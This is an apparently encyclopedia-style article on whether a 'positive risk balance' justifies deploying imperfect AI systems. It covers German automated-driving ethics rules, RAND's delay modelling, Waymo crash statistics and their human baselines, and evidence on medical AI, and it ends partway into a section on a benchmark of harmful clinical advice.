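# Positive risk balance as a reason to deploy imperfect AI systems

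## What a positive risk balance is and where the idea comes from

A system has a positive risk balance when, on the best available estimate, it will cause less total harm than people doing the same task would. The phrase comes from the regulation of automated driving. A driverless car can pass this test even if it kills people, as long as it kills fewer than human drivers would have. Similar reasoning now appears in debates about medical AI, about AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user with little supervision), and about whether to develop general AI (AI able to do most cognitive work) sooner rather than later.

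The net-benefit argument is that a positive risk balance is enough to justify deploying a system, or even to require it. It is hard to dispute that when a machine does a dangerous job with less harm than people do, keeping people in the job leads to more deaths. But imperfect systems rarely just reduce the harm people already do. They also fail in ways of their own, and so injure some people who would have been safe without them. Much of the dispute over risk balances is about these new victims.

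### Two German rules

In 2016 Germany's Federal Ministry of Transport and Digital Infrastructure (BMVI) set up a fourteen-member commission to draft ethical guidelines for automated driving. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired it. Its members included philosophers, lawyers, an auxiliary bishop, the chairman of the national consumer federation and executives of Daimler and Volkswagen. BMVI's *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) contains the commission's twenty rules. Rules 2 and 3 made safer roads, previously a general hope, a condition for licensing automated driving systems.

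Under rule 2, licensing an automated system is "not justifiable unless it promises" to do less harm than human drivers do. The Commission described this as a positive balance of risks. Under rule 3, residual risks that no available technology can remove do not rule out introducing automated driving, provided the balance is "fundamentally positive". The Commission's precedent was the electronically controlled lift, which people once feared would fail but which is now among the safest means of transport despite occasional malfunctions.

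The word "unless" in rule 2 makes a reduction in harm a necessary condition for a licence. It does not make the reduction sufficient, just as good eyesight is required for a driving licence but is not enough to earn one. The net-benefit argument depends on the reduction being sufficient, which rule 2 does not establish. Rule 3 comes closer because it removes one objection to deployment, but that alone does not justify deploying a system.

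The rest of the report confirms the narrower reading. Rule 14 adds another necessary condition, that automated driving is justifiable only to the extent that attacks on the software would not lastingly destroy public confidence in road transport. Rule 9 forbids those who create the risks of mobility to sacrifice people who have no part in them. Rule 2 itself begins by putting the protection of individuals above utilitarian considerations. The Commission came closest to the net-benefit argument in rule 6, but that rule states only that introducing highly automated driving "may be socially and ethically mandated" where it can limit damage, and it calls a legal duty to use such systems ethically questionable.

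### The sum, and an invented example

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) describes how the driverless-taxi company Waymo assesses its own cars. It uses the standard engineering definition of risk, which combines the probability that a harm occurs with how severe it is. A risk balance is the difference between two risks defined this way.

$$B = \sum_i r_i^{H}\, s_i \;-\; \sum_i r_i^{A}\, s_i$$

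Here *i* is a type of harm, such as death, serious injury or minor injury. Harm *i* occurs at rate $r_i^{H}$ under human performance (the comparator) and at rate $r_i^{A}$ under the automated system, and $s_i$ is its severity. Both rates need the same unit, such as events per hundred million miles. The balance is positive when *B* is greater than zero.

The formula is less objective than it looks. Crash statistics can supply the rates for human drivers, but somebody has to decide how severe each harm is, such as how many broken legs weigh as much as a death. People often avoid this decision by counting only deaths. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes the fatality rate as the typical measure and recommends adding major injuries, minor injuries and perhaps property damage. Whether the balance is positive can then depend on the weights. For example, a car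 that brakes hard at every ambiguous shadow might prevent deaths but cause many more neck injuries.

The system's own rates are also hard to estimate, because there are hardly any crashes to count before deployment. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes the usual method. Engineers collect traffic scenarios from vehicles already on the road and work out how often each one arises. They then simulate the automated car in those scenarios to estimate how probable a crash is and how badly it would hurt the people involved. For each scenario, they multiply its frequency by the probability of a crash and the severity of the harm. The estimated risk is the sum of these products over every scenario the car is designed to handle.

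In a hypothetical case where deaths are the only harm, human performance would cause 100 deaths over some period. An automated system in the same role prevents 40 of these deaths but causes 20 that would not otherwise have happened, so 80 people die. The net gain of 20 lives gives the system a positive risk balance, so it passes. Of the 80 people who die, 20 are new victims and 60 would have died either way.

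The formula gives only the net gain of 20 lives. A system that prevented 20 deaths and caused none would score the same, and so would one that prevented 90 and caused 70. These systems would be very different to release onto a road, and anyone who agrees already believes that something besides *B* matters. The 80 deaths are also more visible than the 40 lives saved, because only the people who died can be identified. After a particular crash, it may be hard to establish whether the victim was one of the 60 who would have died anyway or one of the 20 whose deaths the system caused.

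The BMVI report holds that an individual death can still be a wrong even if there are fewer deaths overall. It gives the example of an airbag that inflates improperly and kills someone. The death remains a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything one could reasonably expect to minimise such risks. The Commission was willing to defend programming that minimises the number of victims if it lowers every road user's risk equally, but refused to conclude from this that one life may be offset against another.

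### What the argument has to assume

Four premises carry the step from a positive *B* to a decision to deploy, and each has its own opponents.

Whether an automated vehicle has a positive risk balance depends on which human driving it is compared with. *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Autonomous Vehicles?* (Koopman, 2023), a lecture on safety engineering, uses American figures for 2019, when there were 36,096 road deaths, or 1.10 for every hundred million miles. That average includes drunk drivers, speeders and people without seat belts. Alcohol played a part in 28% of fatal crashes and speed in 26%. The average also includes old cars, while a new automated vehicle has modern crash protection regardless of who or what is driving. The rate also varied by state, from 0.51 in Massachusetts to 1.73 in South Carolina, so a robotaxi with a rate of 1.0 would have a positive balance in South Carolina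 and a negative one in Massachusetts. The choice of comparator is even more contentious in medicine, where the alternative to an AI system might be an average doctor, a careful specialist, a doctor who also uses AI, or no doctor at all.

*The measurement is sound.* Deaths are rare per mile, so a record without any proves little. At the American average, ten million miles of human driving would produce about 0.11 deaths, so ordinary drivers would complete that distance without a death roughly nine times in ten. Doubts about measurement are strongest where many copies of one system can fail together from a single fault (a common-cause failure), because a record of scattered, independent mistakes gives little warning of it. That worry is prominent in the dispute over AI agents and also arises in the dispute over whether harm can be undone, where the feared event may be one that no record could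 contain.

*Harms to different people may be added up.* Counting 40 deaths prevented and 20 caused as a gain of 20 lives assumes that saving one person can offset the death of another. Some critics deny that this is always allowed. They ask who bears the harm, especially when total risk falls but rises for one group, such as pedestrians, or whether the people at risk ever agreed to it.

*Delay also causes harm.* While the hypothetical system waits for approval, 100 people die in each period instead of 80. This premise turns permission to deploy into something like a duty, and it makes caution look harmful. Opponents reply that waiting can still be justified when the system is improving and its worst failures would be permanent. The debate about general AI also raises the question of whether to count people who do not yet exist among those whom delay or haste would harm.

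Someone can accept the arithmetic behind a positive risk balance and still doubt its premises. Answering questions after the lecture, Koopman suggested that automated vehicles should be a hundred times better than human drivers, with a factor of ten for uncertainty about how they will really perform and another ten because they redistribute risk among people. The tens are round numbers, not measurements, but together they add a large safety margin for doubts about two of the premises. The invented system, with 80 deaths against 100, falls far short of that margin.

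### Rival tests of "safe enough"

The positive risk balance is closely related to GAMAB, a safety engineering criterion that predates driverless cars. GAMAB, from the French *globalement au moins aussi bon*, requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the existing one. Koopman calls the positive risk balance a utilitarian version of GAMAB, with the human driver in place of the existing system.

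Two other criteria can reject the invented system, which easily passes GAMAB. Under ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), a developer must reduce every identified risk unless the cost of doing so is extreme. The system therefore fails if a cheap repair would have saved even a few of the 20 new victims, however much the system benefited the 40. Minimum endogenous mortality, or MEM, permits a system only if the risk it adds has a minimal effect on the overall risk people already face, so the benefit to the 40 doesn't count.

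The most important criterion in current practice is absence of unreasonable risk. Favarò and colleagues describe it as the present industry definition of safety and, in the United States, a regulatory requirement for putting vehicles on public roads. ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, defines an unreasonable risk as one "judged to be unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". This definition does not mention human drivers, so a car could in principle cause less total harm than they do and still pose an unreasonable risk, if it caused that harm in a way people were not prepared to accept. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) builds on earlier work that also concluded that a lower net risk than a human driver's is not enough. It lists complications including negligence, equity and risk transfer,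 in which risk rises for one group while total risk falls.

European law combines the two ideas. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) points out that neither UN Regulation 157 nor the EU's implementing regulation 2022/1426 defines risk or safety. Both define only unreasonable risk, as an overall level of risk to the vehicle's occupants and other road users above that of "a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". This is also a risk balance, but its baseline is stricter because it excludes drunk and distracted drivers.

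Waymo considers more than the comparison with human drivers when it approves a new release of its driving system. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria for approval. One compares predicted collision rates, broken down by severity, with a human benchmark. Another compares the car with a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the conflict, in situations started by someone else. Others cover cybersecurity, traffic rules, behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, and cars that stop where they should not. Waymo uses both statistical totals and judgements of single events, and considers the choice between them a false one. It also concedes that the risks from all these sources cannot at present be combined into a fully quantitative total. In 2025 Waymo was the only company running driverless cars at scale in the United States,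 so its concession is a problem for anyone who wants to base a decision on *B* alone, since the collision comparison covers a large part of the total risk but not all of it.

### From ethical rule to engineering target

Industry quickly took up the German test, but turned it from a minimum condition for a licence into a goal. Wood, Robbel and colleagues (2019) wrote *Safety First for Automated Driving* for eleven companies, including Audi, BMW, Daimler, Volkswagen, Intel and Baidu. They made a positive risk balance against the average human driver both their starting point and their overall goal. They also accepted that the balance might be slightly negative in rare scenarios, as long as it stayed positive across all situations. This applies the adding-up premise to engineering, because it lets the people a car spares in common scenarios outweigh a person it injures in a rare one.

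Even so, the target was demanding. By their figures, fatal crashes are an average of 228 million kilometres of driving apart in the United States, and as many as 661 million apart on the German Autobahn.

The white paper's structure and much of its vocabulary reappear in *Road vehicles — Safety and cybersecurity for automated driving systems* (2020), a technical report of the International Organization for Standardization usually cited as ISO/TR 4804. The report sets two aims, to achieve a positive risk balance and to avoid unreasonable risk. It also separates leading measures, which engineers can assess before deployment, from lagging measures such as crash statistics, which they can assess only afterwards. As the report defines them, leading measures indicate that developers have followed techniques meant to achieve a positive balance, but only lagging measures can confirm that they succeeded.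 Licensing comes before deployment, when nobody can yet confirm that a system reduces harm, so Rule 2 refers to a system that "promises" less harm.

The risk balance is less prominent in the successor document. The contents of the draft, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2024), list "quantitative risk balance" as one of five example solutions for defining acceptable risk, alongside absence of unreasonable risk. ISO published the final version, *Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), that April and had marked it for revision by December.

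None of these documents prescribes how a company should show that its risk balance is positive. BMW looked for a procedure in other industries and chose drug approval. Its engineers reasoned that aviation was a poor model because pilots continue to supervise the autopilot, while a driver in an automated car becomes a passenger. Drug makers have a more similar problem, since they must seek approval with limited data, know that rare harms may appear only after launch, and have to tell users about bad effects as well as good ones.

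BMW's engineers borrowed an eight-step procedure called PrOACT-URL, which came out of work for the European Medicines Agency. The developer states the problem, sets the objectives, describes the alternatives, estimates the consequences of each, weighs the trade-offs and reports the uncertainty. The regulator then judges how much risk is tolerable and checks the decision against similar ones. BMW added a loop that feeds observations from cars on the road back into the assessment. The engineers did not use frameworks that put a price on injuries, because they read the German report as ruling that out.

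With this method, it isn't always obvious which crashes to count. If a system drives only on motorways and never above 130 km/h, a human driver's crash at 180 km/h is outside its range, but it still counts because the system would have prevented it by never driving that fast. When BMW simulated an example system of this kind, the risk of a crash fell in most scenarios. It rose in a few, typically when the system reached its limits, no driver took over, and it braked to a stop in its lane.

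## The case for deploying cars that are safer than human drivers

Road crashes killed 39,345 people in the United States in 2024, about 108 a day. If a car that crashes less often than human drivers is ready and a regulator keeps it off the road, some people will die in crashes it would have prevented. Nobody can identify them, because their deaths look like any other traffic deaths. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) defends research on the ethics of these cars, but concedes that perhaps the strongest argument against such research is that anything that slows automation indirectly harms the people who die in the meantime.

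The 2024 figures come from *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues. They work for Waymo, so they have an interest in the argument, but they also cite airbags, a precedent that does not depend on Waymo. Early airbags were dangerous to some of the people they were meant to protect, such as occupants sitting out of position. By one estimate, airbags caused 320 deaths in the United States up to the start of 2009. The American road safety regulator, NHTSA, estimates that frontal airbags saved 50,457 lives between 1975 and 2017. Some of the 320 were new victims in the sense that matters here. Engineers reduced the danger by studying airbags already in use.

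Some doctors now argue for deployment as a matter of public health. In a December 2025 essay, the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin treated slow adoption as a public-health failure. Waymo also cites medical professionals who regard its safety record as a public-health breakthrough. Once people think of a safer car as an effective treatment, they expect anyone who withholds it to explain why.

### RAND's estimate of what waiting costs

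The best-known attempt to quantify the effect of delay is *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), from RAND, an American non-profit research organisation. It compares a policy of allowing automated cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies of waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

Their method is simple enough to follow by hand. The documentation, *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (2017), lists what the user has to supply. The user first describes a future without automated cars: how many miles Americans drive each year and how the safety of ordinary cars changes. Then come the date on which automated cars arrive, how fast they take over the driving, and whether they lead people to travel more. Lastly the user sets how safe the new cars are at first, how quickly they improve, and whether cars already sold can receive the improvements.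 In simplified form, the number of deaths in year *t* is

$$D_t = M_t\,\big[(1-a_t)\,h_t + a_t\,v_t\big]$$

where $M_t$ is the total miles driven, $a_t$ is the share that automated cars drive, and $h_t$ and $v_t$ are the deaths per mile in human-driven and automated cars. Subtracting $D_t$ from the deaths in the future without automated cars gives the lives saved that year, and adding up the years gives the total.

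The entry standard matters little in this calculation because automated cars drive few miles at first. Suppose roads would otherwise kill 37,000 people a year, roughly the American toll in 2016, and automated cars drive 1% of the miles in their first year. If they are 10% safer than people, they save 37 lives, and if they are 90% safer, they save 333. Requiring the safer cars would therefore save about 300 more lives that year. Decades later, when the cars drive 80% of the miles and are 90% safer, they save more than 26,000 lives a year. A policy that delays this widespread use would have to save enough lives elsewhere to offset the lives lost to the delay.

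RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two hypothetical scenarios. In the first, cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020. Buyers are wary, and the cars take 40 years to account for 80% of miles driven, but by 2035 they are about 90% safer than the human drivers of 2017. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, regulators wait for nearly perfect cars, which arrive in 2040. People trust these cars more, so they reach 80% of miles in 30 years. They save 580,000 lives by 2070, about half as many as in the first scenario.

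Kalra and Groves modeled 500 possible futures. Introducing the cars early saved more lives than waiting in most of these futures over the short term and in all of them over the long term, sometimes by more than half a million. The model does not predict how fast people will buy the cars or how fast the cars will improve, so the result shows only that waiting was not the better long-term policy under any combination of assumptions the researchers tried.

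This argument depends largely on the assumption that cars improve mainly by driving on public roads in large numbers. Waiting did about as well as early deployment only in scenarios where cars improved quickly without widespread deployment, which Kalra and Groves thought implausible. If developers can get most of the improvement from small fleets and simulation, a strict entry standard does much less harm, because cars reach it sooner.

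The authors were also more cautious than their title suggests. Kalra warned that a backlash against one crash could halt the industry and so cause the greatest loss of life. They concede that a standard of just better than average "may be too permissive given social expectations" and suggest that a middle ground might save the most lives, in a passage quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* (2017). RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband co-founded Nuro, a company developing automated vehicles, and stated that he had no influence on the work.

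### Cars that are still worse than people

A more radical argument is that cars should go on the road while they are still more dangerous than human drivers, because they improve by driving. Kalra and Groves did not include such a policy in their comparison, although in their documentation they raise the question of small short-term risks that lead to larger gains later.

The same arithmetic seems to justify deploying cars that are less safe than human drivers. In the invented example, cars that were 10% worse than people would cause 37 extra deaths in their first year. If deploying them brought forward by one year the time when they save 26,000 lives, the lives saved would far outnumber the extra deaths. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, call this a long-view utilitarian argument. They suspect the industry of relying on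 it indirectly when it cites a moral imperative to save lives as a reason for light regulation. They point to the death that a test vehicle caused in 2018, long before a fatal crash would be expected at human rates.

A positive risk balance cannot justify deploying cars before they are safer than human drivers, because the balance is not yet positive. The justification rests entirely on a forecast that the cars will improve. If that never happens, the early deaths will have brought no benefit. Even if they do improve, the people who benefit are later road users. Koopman and Widen treat this as a transfer of risk from future road users to present ones and ask how heavily to discount a benefit that may not arrive. The German commission's rule 2 would forbid licensing such cars. Someone can accept RAND's entire comparison and still reject this policy, and the rest of the case for driverless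 cars does not depend on it.

### Robotaxi crashes up to June 2026

Kalra and Groves had to assume how safe the cars would be, but there is now a large record for one company, Waymo. Its public data cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The comparison group is all human drivers in the same areas. Waymo counts every crash that involved contact with its car, whoever was at fault, unless the car was parked in a valid space.

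Waymo's cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, which is 82% fewer. Crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle were also 82% less frequent. Crashes that caused serious injury or death were 95% less frequent, or 55 fewer than human drivers would have had, which implies about three such crashes instead of 58.

Three serious crashes is a small count, and it may be low partly by luck. The standard 95% confidence interval around a count of three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8. If the human rate is taken as known, the true reduction in serious crashes could be between about 85% and 99%. The injury figure is based on roughly 180 crashes, so the same calculation gives a narrower range of about 79% to 85%.

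The reduction varied a good deal by type of crash:

| Type of injury crash | Expected at human rates | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Side-to-side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |
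| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Waymo's record is weakest on front-to-rear crashes, which make up nearly half of the injury crashes its cars were in. However, the counts don't separate crashes where the Waymo hit the car in front from those where another car hit it from behind. Waymo's cars had 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag went off, against an expected 13, but the difference is too small to be statistically significant.

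Waymo's researchers published an earlier version of this comparison in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, when the cars had driven 56.7 million miles. Waymo reports reductions in injury crashes of 92% for pedestrians, 82% for both cyclists and motorcyclists, and 96% at intersections. Those figures have changed little while the mileage has grown almost fivefold, so early luck is unlikely to explain them.

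Outside researchers have found a smaller but still large difference. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. These rates are for crashes, while Waymo's headline figures are for injuries and airbag deployments, so the percentages need not match. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) describes Austin as an exception, though Waymo's own data put injury crashes there 84% below the human rate.

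A car that has 82% fewer injury crashes meets both the 10% and the 75% standards, at least on injuries and on the streets where it drives, so the case for letting it expand is much stronger than the one Kalra and Groves had to make. But Waymo reached that level in 271 million miles, less than a hundredth of one per cent of the 3.3 trillion miles that Americans drive in a year. That looks like the rapid improvement without widespread deployment that Kalra and Groves had thought implausible, and it weakens RAND's case for admitting the next company's car when it is only 10% safer than human drivers.

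### Which human drivers?

These percentages all depend on the human injury rate used as the benchmark. Waymo's injury rate varies only modestly across its five cities, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. The human benchmark varies more, from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's reduction is larger in San Francisco (90%) than in Los Angeles (65%) mostly because human drivers in San Francisco have a higher injury rate.

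Koopman and Widen say the human baseline depends on the road, the light and weather, the age and equipment of the car, who is driving, and who gets hit. Road type alone can make a comparison misleading. In Pennsylvania, state highways outside the Interstate system, the most dangerous class of road, have about five times as many deaths per mile as the Turnpike, the safest. Waymo's 82% reduction is a ratio of 5.6 to one, so a mismatch in road type as large as Pennsylvania's could account for nearly all of it.

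A fair comparison requires a human baseline that matches where and how the cars drive. Waymo builds its baseline from passenger-vehicle crashes and mileage in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways and giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Scanlon and colleagues report that during early testing in San Francisco, the cars drove in areas with fewer crashes than the county average. After the commercial launch they moved to denser districts, where the baseline crash rate for human drivers was over 30% above the county's. An unweighted county average would therefore have overstated the cars' safety relative to human drivers during testing and understated it after the launch.

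The unit used to count crashes can also make a comparison misleading. Suppose two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then collide with each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but two crashed vehicles. A robotaxi that drives 100 miles and then collides with someone has done as well as either driver, but it looks twice as dangerous if an analyst divides human crashes, instead of crashed vehicles, by total miles. Waymo counts crashed vehicles for both humans and robotaxis.

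The human and Waymo data still don't match exactly. The human mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo cannot adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. Waymo also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates people never report to the police. This is a national estimate and may not fit these cities. Without the correction, the reduction would be about 74%.

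Whether to include drunk drivers in the human average is partly a policy choice. Alcohol is involved in 28% of fatal crashes, but drunk drivers cover only a small share of the miles, so excluding them would lower the human death rate by roughly 28%. A car 10% safer than the average driver would then be about a quarter more dangerous than a sober driver, and a regulator who approved it would be letting sober people replace their own driving with something less safe. A car 82% safer than the average driver would still be about 75% safer than the remaining drivers, even if alcohol accounted for 28% of injuries as well.

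Waymo defends the all-drivers baseline on the grounds that it measures the effect on roads as they are, including drunk drivers. This is reasonable if robotaxis replace a cross-section of trips, or if they take home people who would otherwise have driven drunk. It is less convincing for a passenger who would have driven sober. Waymo would also like a crash rate for unimpaired drivers, but nobody records how many miles they drive.

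### The risk subsidy

The age of the car also matters. In Koopman and Widen's example, the average car in the human fleet is 12 years old and lacks recent safety equipment. One result is what they call a risk subsidy, in which good equipment makes a bad driver look safer.

Suppose human drivers in the existing fleet cause 100 deaths. If all their cars had automatic emergency braking, which stops a car when it detects an imminent collision, the same drivers would cause 80. A company fits the same braking to its automated car, and the computer driver causes 90. The car has a positive risk balance because it causes 10% fewer deaths than the fleet. But the computer is a worse driver than the people it replaces, who would cause 10 fewer deaths with the same braking. A buyer who switched off the computer driver and drove the same car by hand would be safer.

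Koopman and Widen describe this as one possible outcome when a person must continuously supervise the automation, and they cite a 2023 analysis by Noah Goodall that found something similar. Early adopters of one automated driving feature crashed an estimated 11% more often with the feature on than with it off, after adjustment. The cars still did much better than the American fleet as a whole, which mostly lacked comparable safety equipment. Both comparisons can be correct. People can use the fleet comparison to decide whether to buy the new car, but they need the comparison with the feature off to decide whether to let it drive.

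There is some evidence that little of robotaxis' safety advantage comes from newer vehicle technology. By Waymo's account, emergency braking prevents about half of the crashes in which a car runs into the one ahead, and these are about a quarter of all crashes. Emergency braking would therefore prevent about an eighth of all crashes, which could easily explain a 10% improvement but not an 82% one. A study of insurance claims with the reinsurer Swiss Re gives more direct evidence. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Human drivers did better in newer cars, but still had far more claims than Waymo.

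Empty cars may also account for part of Waymo's lower injury rate. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger. A crash can't injure anyone inside an empty car, whereas a human-driven car always has at least a driver. Waymo answers that airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes fell by the same 82%. Empty seats also can't explain the fall in injuries to pedestrians and cyclists.

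Empty miles matter more when risk is measured per useful mile. If half of Waymo's miles everywhere were empty, it would have about 1.3 injury crashes per million miles with a passenger. That is still about 64% below the human rate of 3.77, but a much smaller reduction than the 82% found when all miles are counted.

### Why deaths take so long to compare

None of the percentages so far is for deaths alone, although RAND's argument is about deaths. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven far enough for one to mean much. At the national average of 1.20 deaths per hundred million miles, 271.3 million miles would produce about 3.3 deaths. A fleet with that death rate would have no deaths over that distance about 4% of the time and at most one about 16% of the time, so a single death is enough to make a fairly persuasive record inconclusive.

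Such a death may have little to do with how the car drives. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a car in Dallas struck a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died. Under a rule that counts every contact regardless of fault, a crash like this counts toward Waymo's total. The rule is sound because human drivers' totals include such crashes too, but with an expected count of three, a single one can change the result a lot.

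The number of miles needed to show that a car is safer than a human driver depends on how much safer it is. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* gives a threshold of 482 million kilometres, about 300 million miles, without any fatal crash for 99% confidence. A car that is only 10% safer would need about 29 billion miles, more than a hundred times what Waymo has driven. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 350 deaths and the car about 315. Chance alone moves a count of that size by about 18 in either direction, so a gap of 35 is roughly the smallest that passes the usual 95% test. No developer could show before deployment, by counting deaths, that its car met RAND's preferred entry standard, and Kalra and Groves acknowledged that there was no accepted way of telling when a car had reached a given level of safety.

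Less severe crashes can provide early evidence about deaths. They are far more common, so the comparison settles sooner, and the large reductions at every level of severity make it hard to believe that deaths have gone up. Waymo's count of serious crashes includes fatal ones and totals only about three, so at most about three crashes can have killed anyone, apart from any for which Waymo could not obtain the police report. Waymo also simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of the drivers involved. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is weaker evidence than the road data because Waymo built and ran the simulation itself.

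Koopman and Widen accept that data on injuries and property damage will provide evidence earlier, but doubt how well they predict deaths. Using them this way assumes that minor and fatal crashes have similar causes and rise and fall together. A faulty software update could break that link by causing a cluster of severe crashes across the fleet. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, adds that every software update, change of equipment and new operating area makes past data less representative of the cars now on the road. The reduction in serious crashes has persisted through such changes so far. It was 92% in an earlier update from Waymo, 94% at 220 million miles according to Quartz (2026), and 95% at 271 million. But these are running totals, so a recent deterioration would take a long time to show.

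Waymo's expansion onto freeways has already caused trouble. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that in November 2026 California called the company's robotaxis an "imminent hazard" and took them off the state's freeways after repeated incidents in construction zones, and that Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Waymo's benchmarks cover only surface streets because it has driven too few freeway miles to compare, so nobody yet knows whether the risk balance on freeways is positive.

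## The case for medical AI that outperforms doctors

Waymo can compare its cars with a human crash rate drawn from police reports and mileage surveys, but nobody keeps a similar record for doctors. Most diagnostic mistakes never reach a database, and many people who might use a medical AI have no doctor. People who make the net-benefit argument about medicine mostly disagree about what to compare the AI with.

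### The care people actually get

In *Compared with What?*, a 2024 essay in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the physician and computer scientist Isaac Kohane made the mildest version of the argument. He argued only that AI should be measured against the care patients actually receive. Someone who agrees could still conclude from that comparison that a particular system should stay off the market.

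Robert Wachter, who runs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, thinks AI already compares well with the care patients get now. His essay for The New York Times, *Stop Worrying, and Let A.I. Help Save Your Life* (2026), cites the saying "Don't compare me to the Almighty, compare me to the alternative". The alternative, as he describes it, is a health system that fails too many patients, costs too much and frustrates everyone. But he wants regulators to closely vet any AI that acts without a clinician, as well as AI inside machines such as insulin pumps and surgical robots, where a mistake can be catastrophic and a doctor has little chance to check the result.

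Wachter's standard therefore gets stricter as supervision decreases, but the formula for a risk balance does not. One reason to be stricter is that *B* is only an estimate, and an error in it is likely to do less damage when a doctor checks the output.

Wachter told the health policy podcast Tradeoffs that Americans with good insurance can see a doctor, while many others end up in an emergency room. He expects a basic tier of care, like coach class on an aeroplane, in which AI manages most chronic disease and people who can afford it pay extra to see a human doctor. He thinks this could be an improvement if it gives more people adequate care.

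Many people already consult AI about their health on their own. Axios' *The era of Doctor AI is already here* (2026) reports OpenAI figures from January 2026 showing that more than 40 million people ask ChatGPT about health every day, and that about a quarter of its 800 million regular users do so each week. For some of them the alternative is no care, and Scientific American quotes a defender of these tools who calls them "better than nothing".

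That is plausible for a rash that no doctor would otherwise have looked at, but much less so for an emergency. Someone with no regular doctor can still go to an emergency room with chest pain, so a chatbot that persuades them to stay home deprives them of care they would have had. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* describes a test of ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues gave it 60 cases written by clinicians and found significant limitations in how it matched acute problems to the right level of care.

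### What a breast-screening trial can establish

The best evidence that AI improves on unaided doctors comes from medical imaging. *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine* (Topol, 2026) describes more accurate image reading as AI's most significant contribution to medicine so far and reports that randomised trials have validated it.

Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report on one of these trials, which included about 106,000 women in Sweden. Two radiologists read each mammogram in one group, and radiologists worked with AI in the other. Radiologists caught 80.5% of cancers at screening with AI and 73.8% without it, and AI did not increase false alarms. Interim results had also shown 44% less reading work with AI, according to a January 2026 ecancer report on the trial.

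Finding a cancer at screening helps a woman only if it improves her outcome. The number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings, is a closer guide to outcomes. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.

To see how these results fit together, suppose the group without AI had 100 cancers, of which radiologists found 74 at screening and 26 appeared between screenings. In an equal-sized group with AI, a 12% reduction leaves about 23 interval cancers. If those are the 19.5% that screening missed, screening must have found about 95. So AI led to about 21 more cancers found at screening, but only 3 fewer between screenings. Some of the other 18 may be cancers caught years before they would have caused symptoms, which can save lives. Others may be slow-growing cancers that would never have caused trouble, and treating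 them harms patients for no benefit. Only longer follow-up can show how many there are of each.

Even with that doubt, a hospital has good reason to adopt the system. It finds more cancers without raising more false alarms, and it reduces the workload of radiologists, who are in short supply. But the trial supports Wachter's position better than any stronger one, because radiologists were still reading the images.

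### When advice could cause severe harm

Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, also advise doctors on tests and treatment. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) measures how dangerous their advice could be with a benchmark built from 100 cases in which primary care doctors at Stanford had written to a specialist for advice. Physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a particular test or starting a particular drug, by how much good or harm each would do. A model can fail by omission, leaving out something the patient needs, or by commission, recommending something harmful. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians who rated the action agreed that it was.

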